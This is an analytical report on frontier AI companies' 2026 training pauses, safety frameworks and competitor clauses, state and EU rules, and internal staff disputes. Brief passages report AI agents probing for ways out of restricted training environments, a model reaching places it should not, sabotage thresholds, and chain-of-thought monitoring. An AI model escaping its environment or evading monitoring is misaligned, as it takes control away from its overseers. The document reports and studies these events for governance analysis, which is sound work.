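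| OpenAI: its largest planned run of that kind | Until 28 August | The same incident and early findings about Astra | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI: parts of Astra's development and release | Several weeks from August | Test results | Some Astra training and tests |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Security incident | Attempts by AI agents to break OpenAI's defences |
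| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | Researchers' concerns | Work on a successor |
| Anthropic: first-stage training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November | Higher internal standards | Smaller research projects |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | No end date | Safeguards against misuse | Earlier models |

The summer pause affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models could use tools. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, many other jobs had not yet moved to more secure systems, and safety research had priority for the move.

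Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not follow it at the time. On 14 August Anthropic had said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if staff followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had begun slowing its work before Anthropic's statement, and it kept its largest run on hold for another two weeks afterwards, knowing that Anthropic did not plan to pause.

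Competition may even have encouraged the pause. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety group Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without one. Several senior safety staff had already left. But he expected market pressure and the difficulty of checking whether a model behaves as intended to influence how long such efforts last.

The September pause was broader and apparently set OpenAI back more. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and used AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days. OpenAI later spoke of a "real competitive cost", but the published accounts give no figure for it.

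The eleven-day stop was probably longer than the time testers had with o3 in 2025. If OpenAI could stop its most important work for that long, it could presumably have tested o3 for a few more days. But by 2026 OpenAI was much richer and could no longer regard an accident as hypothetical.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers voiced concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It cancelled the release rather than delaying it, although the successor soon followed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed that the last of them ranked first in a comparison of coding agents. OpenAI kept selling other models and seeking customers. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that on 2 December OpenAI agreed to offer its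 GPT-6 models, including Astra, in a coding tool owned by its rival SpaceX.

Anthropic's delay is the longest whose length is known. Amodei announced on 30 November that pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, would start in January instead of November. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others.

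Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. For a laboratory three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is about half the lead. The real loss should be smaller, because Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

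Anthropic had gone public only eleven days before the announcement, so a delay could now disappoint public shareholders. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quoted Amodei's phrase "costly delays". OpenAI responded within hours with its proposal for shared standards but announced no delay of its own. Google had released its latest model less than two weeks earlier. This roughly fits Gan's model of three competing laboratories, in which one company's caution draws only a weak response from the others, but a few days is too short a time to judge.

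All these pauses lasted weeks, and other research continued during most of them. Their length is consistent with a weaker version of the employees' claim, that a rich company can slow down alone for a while but probably not for the extra year or two that Amodei wants. This is a guess, because nobody has tested a pause that long.

The companies have also tried to make caution routine. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology website IT之家, OpenAI said in November that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and accepted that this would slow its releases. It had also built a system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with research on later ones, a fixed period that is harder to shorten quietly than a review with no set length.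 The wait does not apply to safety research.

Nearly all of these records concern two of the richest AI companies in the world. Startups have little reason to announce that they postponed a launch to finish testing, and reporters have little reason to ask. The lack of similar stories about smaller developers is therefore almost no evidence of how often they wait.

### Whether reviewers would have stopped the work before anything went wrong

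OpenAI's summer and September pauses show that the company could stop valuable work, but each came after a model had already gone somewhere it should not have. They do not show that reviewers would have persuaded managers to stop a month earlier, when the danger was still a prediction. After an embarrassing incident, managers also have commercial reasons to stop, such as angry customers and the threat of regulation, which may persuade them even if the reviewers do not.

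OpenAI's delay of Astra is better evidence that review can work in advance. The model had not been involved in the summer's incident. Evaluators could not rule out that it had reached a danger level OpenAI had defined beforehand, so the company slowed its release and told the government. It then limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that only six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause in similar circumstances.

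The timing makes it hard to credit the written threshold alone. OpenAI announced the delay less than three weeks after disclosing the summer's incident, when any further accident would have been especially damaging. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra did so after two such incidents in one summer, which may also have made it easier for them to be heard. Amodei said that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, but in his September essay he cited the summer's events at OpenAI as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

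The incidents may have given reviewers more authority, or convinced executives that the risk was greater than they had thought. They may also have made customers and investors more forgiving of a company that took its time, so that waiting did less harm to its business. Only this last effect would mean that competitive pressure had eased.

Internal records could help separate these explanations. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the case produces emails about launch dates, they could show what executives said about their rivals when they approved or refused more testing. Emails from before July 2026 would be the most useful. Axios said the Astra delay might be the first time a frontier laboratory has committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability, so there may be no earlier public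 case to compare it with.

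## Written safety policies of large and small developers compared

Well before the pauses of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had set out in safety frameworks when they would hold a model back. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. A framework does not show how a company behaves, but anyone can compare successive versions to see which promises the company withdrew and what reasons it gave. The frameworks of both OpenAI and Anthropic include rules that take competitors into account.

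### How a safety framework works

A company starts by naming the risks it will test for. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks whether its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems, or speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the company can measure it and it could plausibly kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and people must not already be able to cause it with older tools.

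The company then sets danger levels. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level when it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. It reaches "Critical" when, for example, an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

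When engineers finish a model that might have High capability in biology, they run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for slower tests by experts. If the group decides that the model is High, staff write a second report on how someone might still cause harm and how well each safeguard works. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

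OpenAI's leaders have so much discretion that they hardly need a formal procedure for exceptions. They appoint the members of the company's Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Only the board can reverse their decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

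The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four danger thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one for systems that automate research. The chief executive and a named Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the company has assessed the risks adequately. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. Arguments from competition therefore get more scrutiny than other arguments.

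Both frameworks leave out most of what ethics reviewers do. Anthropic refers readers to its usage policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria for severe harm, though it still bans the use of its products for political manipulation. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that a mandatory test for disinformation had become voluntary. A company that has never promised a particular level of fairness or privacy can lower its standards to match a rival's without invoking any clause or telling anyone.

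### What the competitor clauses allow

OpenAI announced that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Under its framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without such safeguards. It may then relax its own requirements, but only for the same type of danger. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

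These conditions are demanding, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Rivals can also affect a decision without the clause, because the advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Under the framework, the clause's conditions do not apply to that judgement.

Anthropic's policy already had a competitor clause in May 2025, in a footnote. Under the main text, if a model needed stronger safeguards that Anthropic could not provide, even by temporary means, the company would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete it. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Under the footnote, however, Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.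 It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not promise to stay more careful than the rival.

So the pledge to pause that Anthropic later dropped was always at least partly conditional, though someone who read only the main text could reasonably have thought it was unconditional.

Google DeepMind and Meta made looser allowances for rivals in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones, but it set no test for deciding this. Meta's framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A model is presumably less likely to meet that definition once a rival has released an equally dangerous one, so Meta may not have needed a separate clause about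 rivals.

Anthropic went much further in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, but only for a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if it comes with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by automated research.

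If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must match their protection or delay until it can. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to copy it but need not delay.

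| What the company knows about a rival | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable model soon | Full safeguards | Full safeguards | Delay if necessary, while the lead lasts |
| Comparable model, strong safeguards | Full safeguards | Full safeguards | Match the rival, delaying if necessary |
| Comparable model, weak safeguards | May lower them, on conditions | May lower them, on conditions | No promise to delay |
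| Comparable model, unknown safeguards | Full safeguards | Full safeguards | No promise to delay |

(The last column covers only highly capable models.)

The bottom row is probably the most important, because companies know so little about one another's precautions. OpenAI needs evidence that a rival is careless before it can relax its rule, so the rule stays in force when that evidence is missing. Anthropic has to wait only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind, so uncertainty suspends its rule. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

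### Anthropic's reasons and later amendments

Anthropic's main reason for the change is the collective action problem. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it loosened its rules because of competition it expected.

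*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a further reason: the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have obliged the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. The strict rule could therefore have distorted the tests meant to trigger it.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming very difficult and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. There is no sign that the company answered dishonestly, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. But such an uncertain judgement is harder to trust when the company stands to lose months of work by finding that the threshold has been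 crossed.

Anthropic had other reasons for some earlier changes. In October 2024 it moved its full tests from every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It had recently finished a round three days late to improve it. In May 2025 it changed its security standard to no longer require protection against theft by employees with privileged access to its models, since it considered such theft a minor part of the danger. The company based its argument on how attacks happen and didn't mention rivals, though the timing may look suspicious because it first applied the standard to a model eight days later.

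Anthropic has amended the policy repeatedly since February 2026, strengthening some checks and weakening others. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed access to the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200 people.

Anthropic also redefined the threshold for automated research in July. If AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it down equally, so that overall progress stays steady, Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that a steady trend will probably continue. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only above this threshold, so they may now take effect later than they would have under the old definition.

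On 2 April Anthropic had also said explicitly that it remains free to pause when its policy does not require it. Its decision in November to delay its next model was apparently voluntary. That is to its credit, but the next chief executive could choose differently without breaking any promise.

OpenAI's framework had a different gap. In 2025 the company had not yet specified safeguards for Critical models, and it expected to update the framework before it built one. *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical model in September 2026. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had written that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which it would revise. In the meantime it paused only part of Astra's development. The year before, a critique titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical abilities,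 and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### Two firms with the same clause

Defenders of these clauses argue that a careful firm achieves nothing by pausing if it hands the lead to a careless one. In an invented example, two equally advanced firms, Alder and Birch, each have a new model with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and pausing for six months of safety work would reduce that to 2%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 19% if neither firm pauses, 4% if both do, and 12% if only Alder does, so on these figures Alder's lone pause is well worth making.

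The defenders are right only if Alder's absence makes Birch more dangerous. This could happen if Birch hires Alder's researchers, or if it had relied on safety methods that Alder can no longer afford to develop. If Birch's risk rises to 20% as a result, the total is 22%, which is higher than if neither had paused. The break-even point is a Birch risk of about 17%. The argument therefore requires the rival to become about three-quarters more dangerous when the careful firm pauses, and Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of this effect.

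If both firms have a clause like Anthropic's, each must do the six months' work when it has strong evidence that the other is doing the same. If an auditor can show each firm what the other is doing, both can wait and the risk falls to 4%. Without such evidence, neither has to wait and the risk stays at 19%. This resembles the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

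The clause leaves nobody less safe than they would be with no policy. It is worse only than an unconditional promise that both firms would have kept. Whether people see Anthropic's new policy as a serious loss or a small one will therefore depend on whether they expected the company to keep its old pledge under pressure.

Anthropic's clause for a leading company could break this deadlock, because it requires the leader to be careful without waiting for others to do the same. Suppose Alder is six months ahead of Birch, needs nine months of safety work, and considers a lead of two months or less insignificant. After it waits four months, its lead has shrunk to two, so it resumes development with five months of safety work undone. Birch has the same clause but no lead, so it has no duty to wait either. Defenders can point to four months of safety work that might not otherwise have happened.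 Critics can reply that the rule stopped applying as the two firms drew close, when the pressure was greatest.

OpenAI's version has a different weakness, which is that one firm's misjudgment can weaken safeguards at both. Suppose Alder and Birch both use safeguards that stop 80% of attempts at misuse, and each may drop to one percentage point above what it believes the other achieves. If both judge correctly, neither can drop. But if Alder always underestimates Birch by ten points, it puts Birch at 70% and drops to 71%. Birch, which judges Alder correctly, may then drop to 72%. Alder takes this for 62% and drops to 63%, and Birch follows to 64%. Neither firm was careless to begin with, and each believes throughout that it is the more careful one.

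OpenAI's other conditions could stop this slide. Rigorous confirmation should catch Alder's mistake, and so should the duty to share information, if Birch shares some too. The ban on meaningfully increasing the overall risk would also help if the firm compares each new level with the original 80%. If it compares each level only with the previous one, every increase may look too small to matter.

A smaller developer can also set off the slide in safeguards if its AI model is powerful enough, like the reckless entrant in Polborn's model. If a startup releases a High model with almost no safeguards, Alder and Birch may both lower their own safeguards to just above the startup's level, unless they judge that this would add to the danger. Lowering them might well add to the danger if Alder and Birch have millions of customers and the startup has a few thousand.

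### Which developers publish a framework

Most startups never build a model close to these danger levels, so they have little reason to write a framework. The comparison is more useful among companies that train powerful models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, but not the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Smaller companies have also published frameworks, including Cohere, a Canadian developer much smaller than OpenAI, and Magic, a coding startup with a few dozen employees.

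The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks. A panel of independent experts grades each company in six areas, including risk assessments, safety framework and governance. The experts rely on public documents and a questionnaire that companies may decline to answer. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−.

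Leadership fits these grades somewhat better than wealth, age or country. The founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all talked about the dangers of advanced AI from the start, and each company built a safety team early. But xAI's founder had also warned about those dangers for years. Wealth does not explain the grades, since Meta and Alibaba were among the richest companies in the group and did no better than far smaller ones. Age explains little, since Anthropic dates only from 2021. Country explains part of the pattern, because all three Chinese developers were near the bottom, but two American companies were there with them. Eight companies are too few to separate these influences.

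Companies also get higher grades for disclosing more. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing will score badly, while one that publishes a lot may score better than its conduct deserves. This probably lowers the scores of small developers, which have fewer people to write reports and answer questionnaires. It may also lower the scores of Chinese developers if they disclose more to their government than to the public.

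Some of the promises in the large companies' frameworks would be very hard for a small company to copy. OpenAI requires security staff on call around the clock for models it rates High. A week has 168 hours, so keeping even one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees. Anthropic expected in 2025 that its stronger security standard would occupy 5 to 10% of its staff. In a startup of 15 people, that share is about one person, which is too few for round-the-clock coverage.

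Naming a responsible official takes far fewer resources, but it achieves less in a small company, where one founder may be both that official and the chief executive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can at least disagree with the chief executive.

Outside testing is partly optional even at the largest companies. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI uses independent evaluators when it thinks a release warrants them and when they are "available and feasible". Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. A small developer without outside reviewers therefore does not always fall short of what the largest companies have promised.

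### Where the law draws the line

Two state laws use a developer's training compute and annual revenue to determine whether it must have a safety framework. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds.

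The European Union's AI Act has a lower computing threshold than California's law and no revenue threshold. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. A young company with enough funding for a very large training run but little revenue could face the full European duties while being exempt from California's duty to publish a framework.

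Efficient developers can stay below both computing thresholds. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. The model was nevertheless close to the best available at the time. The European Commission can still designate such a model, but only if it first notices the danger.

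Companies that build products on other developers' models mostly fall below the thresholds too. This is reasonable for a small firm whose supplier monitors its use of the model. It is riskier when the firm runs a downloaded copy, because there may be no outside monitoring. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork when governments decide who must prove that their models are safe.

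The law can hold a company to promises that it would otherwise be free to drop. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it could not loosen its rules without saying so. This would not forbid a competitor clause, and a company that used one it had already published would arguably still be following its framework. The law can also restore a risk to a company's safety policies after the company has removed it. A year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework, it included harmful manipulation in a separate document written to meet regulatory obligations.

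Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. Every signatory is a large American company, so the accord adds nothing to what smaller developers have promised.

It could still affect the competitor clauses, because audits of all six companies might provide some of the evidence about rivals that Anthropic says it usually lacks. However, Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards applies only if it has strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model. If DeepSeek or any other developer outside the accord built such a model and disclosed nothing about its safeguards, the promise would not apply, even if all six signatories had done well in their audits.

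## Case histories of disputes inside companies

A safety framework sets out who should judge a model, and disputes inside companies give some idea of what happens when staff object. Emails, a recording and sworn testimony document parts of the best-known disputes, but accounts of other parts come from unnamed employees who spoke to journalists. Disagreements that managers settle quietly seldom reach the press, so the public cases are probably more bitter than most, and the objectors in them probably fared worse.

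### Google and the paper on large language models

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's research team on ethical AI, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. The paper covered the risks of ever larger language models, including the energy used in training, the biases that models absorb from the internet, and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Google already used a language model in its search engine.

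Google's internal publication review at first cleared the paper. In November a vice-president told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of the Google authors. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would agree a leaving date if Google did not meet her conditions. She also criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities in an email to an internal group. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, while Gebru says the company fired her.

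Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote in an email he later published that the authors had submitted the paper for review a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that they had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues answered that Google rarely enforced the two-week rule. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. According to an unnamed source quoted by Axios, she had been searching her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru.

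OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors, about six months before Gebru left Google. A paper warning against such models could have been awkward for a company that wanted to compete with OpenAI. But the published emails concern procedure, the paper's quality and Gebru's treatment, so the link to competition is a guess based on timing.

### Bard and Microsoft's ethics team

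OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google responded with its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that two Google reviewers had concluded that Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements and had tried to stop its launch. The sources also said that Jen Gennai, the head of the reviewers' group, had softened their assessment before passing it on. Bloomberg, which spoke to 18 current and former employees and saw internal documents, reported that she had overruled the reviewers.

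Gennai responded on the record that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in research, product and business, who approved a limited launch as an experiment with extra safeguards. By both accounts, the reviewers could not stop the launch themselves. The two sides disagree about whether the people who could stop it received a fair version of the warning. Google's managers had reportedly declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December, so there is good reason to think a rival influenced the timetable.

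Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. The team had warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, could hurt artists by imitating their styles. Microsoft said it modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

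Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting about the October cut. John Montgomery, a vice-president, told the team that Microsoft's most senior executives were pressing very hard to take OpenAI's latest models and "move them into customers' hands at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined because the pressure had not changed. Microsoft says it kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and increased its overall investment in responsible AI work. Former members of the team replied that their job had been to turn those rules into product decisions.

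This is the most direct public evidence linking executives' haste to the loss of an ethics team. However, Microsoft made the larger cut a month before ChatGPT appeared, and it was OpenAI's partner, so it was hurrying to get ahead of its rivals rather than catch up with them.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the power to do this because the board of the original non-profit still controlled the profit-making subsidiary he ran. According to Silicon UK, Microsoft had invested billions but had no direct say in the company's governance. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, later testified in a lawsuit that before the removal he had sent the independent directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of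 lying.

People have offered several explanations for Altman's firing. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes and had not told it in advance about ChatGPT's release. She had also written a paper that praised Anthropic's restraint, and she said Altman tried to push her off the board because of it. Unnamed sources told Reuters that a research breakthrough had alarmed staff. The law firm WilmerHale, which a later board hired, found a breakdown in trust and concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development.

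These accounts are partly compatible. If Altman misled directors about safety procedures, they could have lost trust in him without thinking any particular product was dangerous. In that case, his removal is weak evidence of a conflict between caution and speed, although people often describe it that way.

The evidence that competition helped Altman return is much stronger. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The board reversed its decision within five days. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that employees who conclude their company is behaving badly have some influence because companies fear losing them. In this dispute, most of the staff used the same influence against the board.

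Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board afterwards. Three directors who had focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told the magazine that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff gained more say over which research on AI risk the company could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

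### A chatbot that Google held back

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, unlike most of these objectors, thought their company was too careful. They helped build conversational models at Google and wanted the public to use them. Google announced one of these models, Meena, in January 2020, but withheld a public demonstration while it worked on safety and bias. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had repeatedly refused the pair's requests to release a chatbot. Shazeer has said that large companies saw too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun.

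The two men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which let users talk to invented personalities. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. Other families also sued. Character.AI added protections for minors and in November 2025 barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle several of the cases, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

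Google's caution delayed a release under its own name but did not keep the product from the public. The caution also did not last. Google released Bard within four months of ChatGPT, and in August 2024 it rehired both founders and paid to license Character.AI's technology. The families named Google as a defendant, but it replied that it had never designed or managed Character.AI's models. The episode supports the idea that a small firm with little reputation to lose may release what a large one will not. It is only one case, however, and the founders' tolerance for risk may matter more than the size of their firm.

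### Military work and adult content

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its executives themselves objected to a customer's request, so this was not a case of managers overruling reviewers. On 27 February the government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and said it would label the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified military work.

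OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits, and Altman asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all developers. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting the two limits. After further criticism, OpenAI added explicit wording on domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". A federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August, according to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026), an article on a minor news site.

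The Pentagon could punish Anthropic partly because it had other developers willing to supply it. Competition thus put pressure on an ethical limit without shortening any review. Anthropic did not give way, and some customers rewarded its refusal. Its app reached the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI accepted weaker limits, because they cannot see how the Pentagon interprets the contract.

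The dispute over adult content at OpenAI was closer to ordinary ethics review. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president in charge of product policy, led the team that wrote the rules for how people could use OpenAI's products. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that she told colleagues she opposed the plan, and that she doubted OpenAI could keep adult material away from teenagers or block content that exploited children. These details come from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources.

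Thubron (2026) reports in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* that an advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked OpenAI to reconsider. LatestLY's *OpenAI Fires Ryan Beiermeister, Vice President of Product Policy* names Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, as the executive overseeing the feature.

OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in January 2026, after a leave of absence. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Nobody has published evidence that settles the matter. The Financial Times reported in March that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely, which was much of what she had wanted.

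xAI's Grok already offered sexual content, and Thubron points out that OpenAI expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026. Either fact could explain why OpenAI wanted the feature. Altman himself described it as a matter of freedom for adult users, which is also a coherent reason, and no public document shows that he was responding to xAI.

### Three dismissals over contacts with outsiders

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. They had warned colleagues about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni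 was also trying to get several companies to agree not to build models that reviewers could not monitor.

OpenAI reportedly opened an inquiry after a September press article about the design of GPT-6 Astra. The company suspected three of its safety researchers of giving design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called them to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

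In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the article. They argue that the leak damaged their work on an agreement between companies. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They say OpenAI was still writing its rules for such work during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them.

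The three AI safety researchers OpenAI fired say it gave them different reasons. Korbak wrote that a manager told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said that the company cited her access to an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that its technical staff failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported doing so within minutes.

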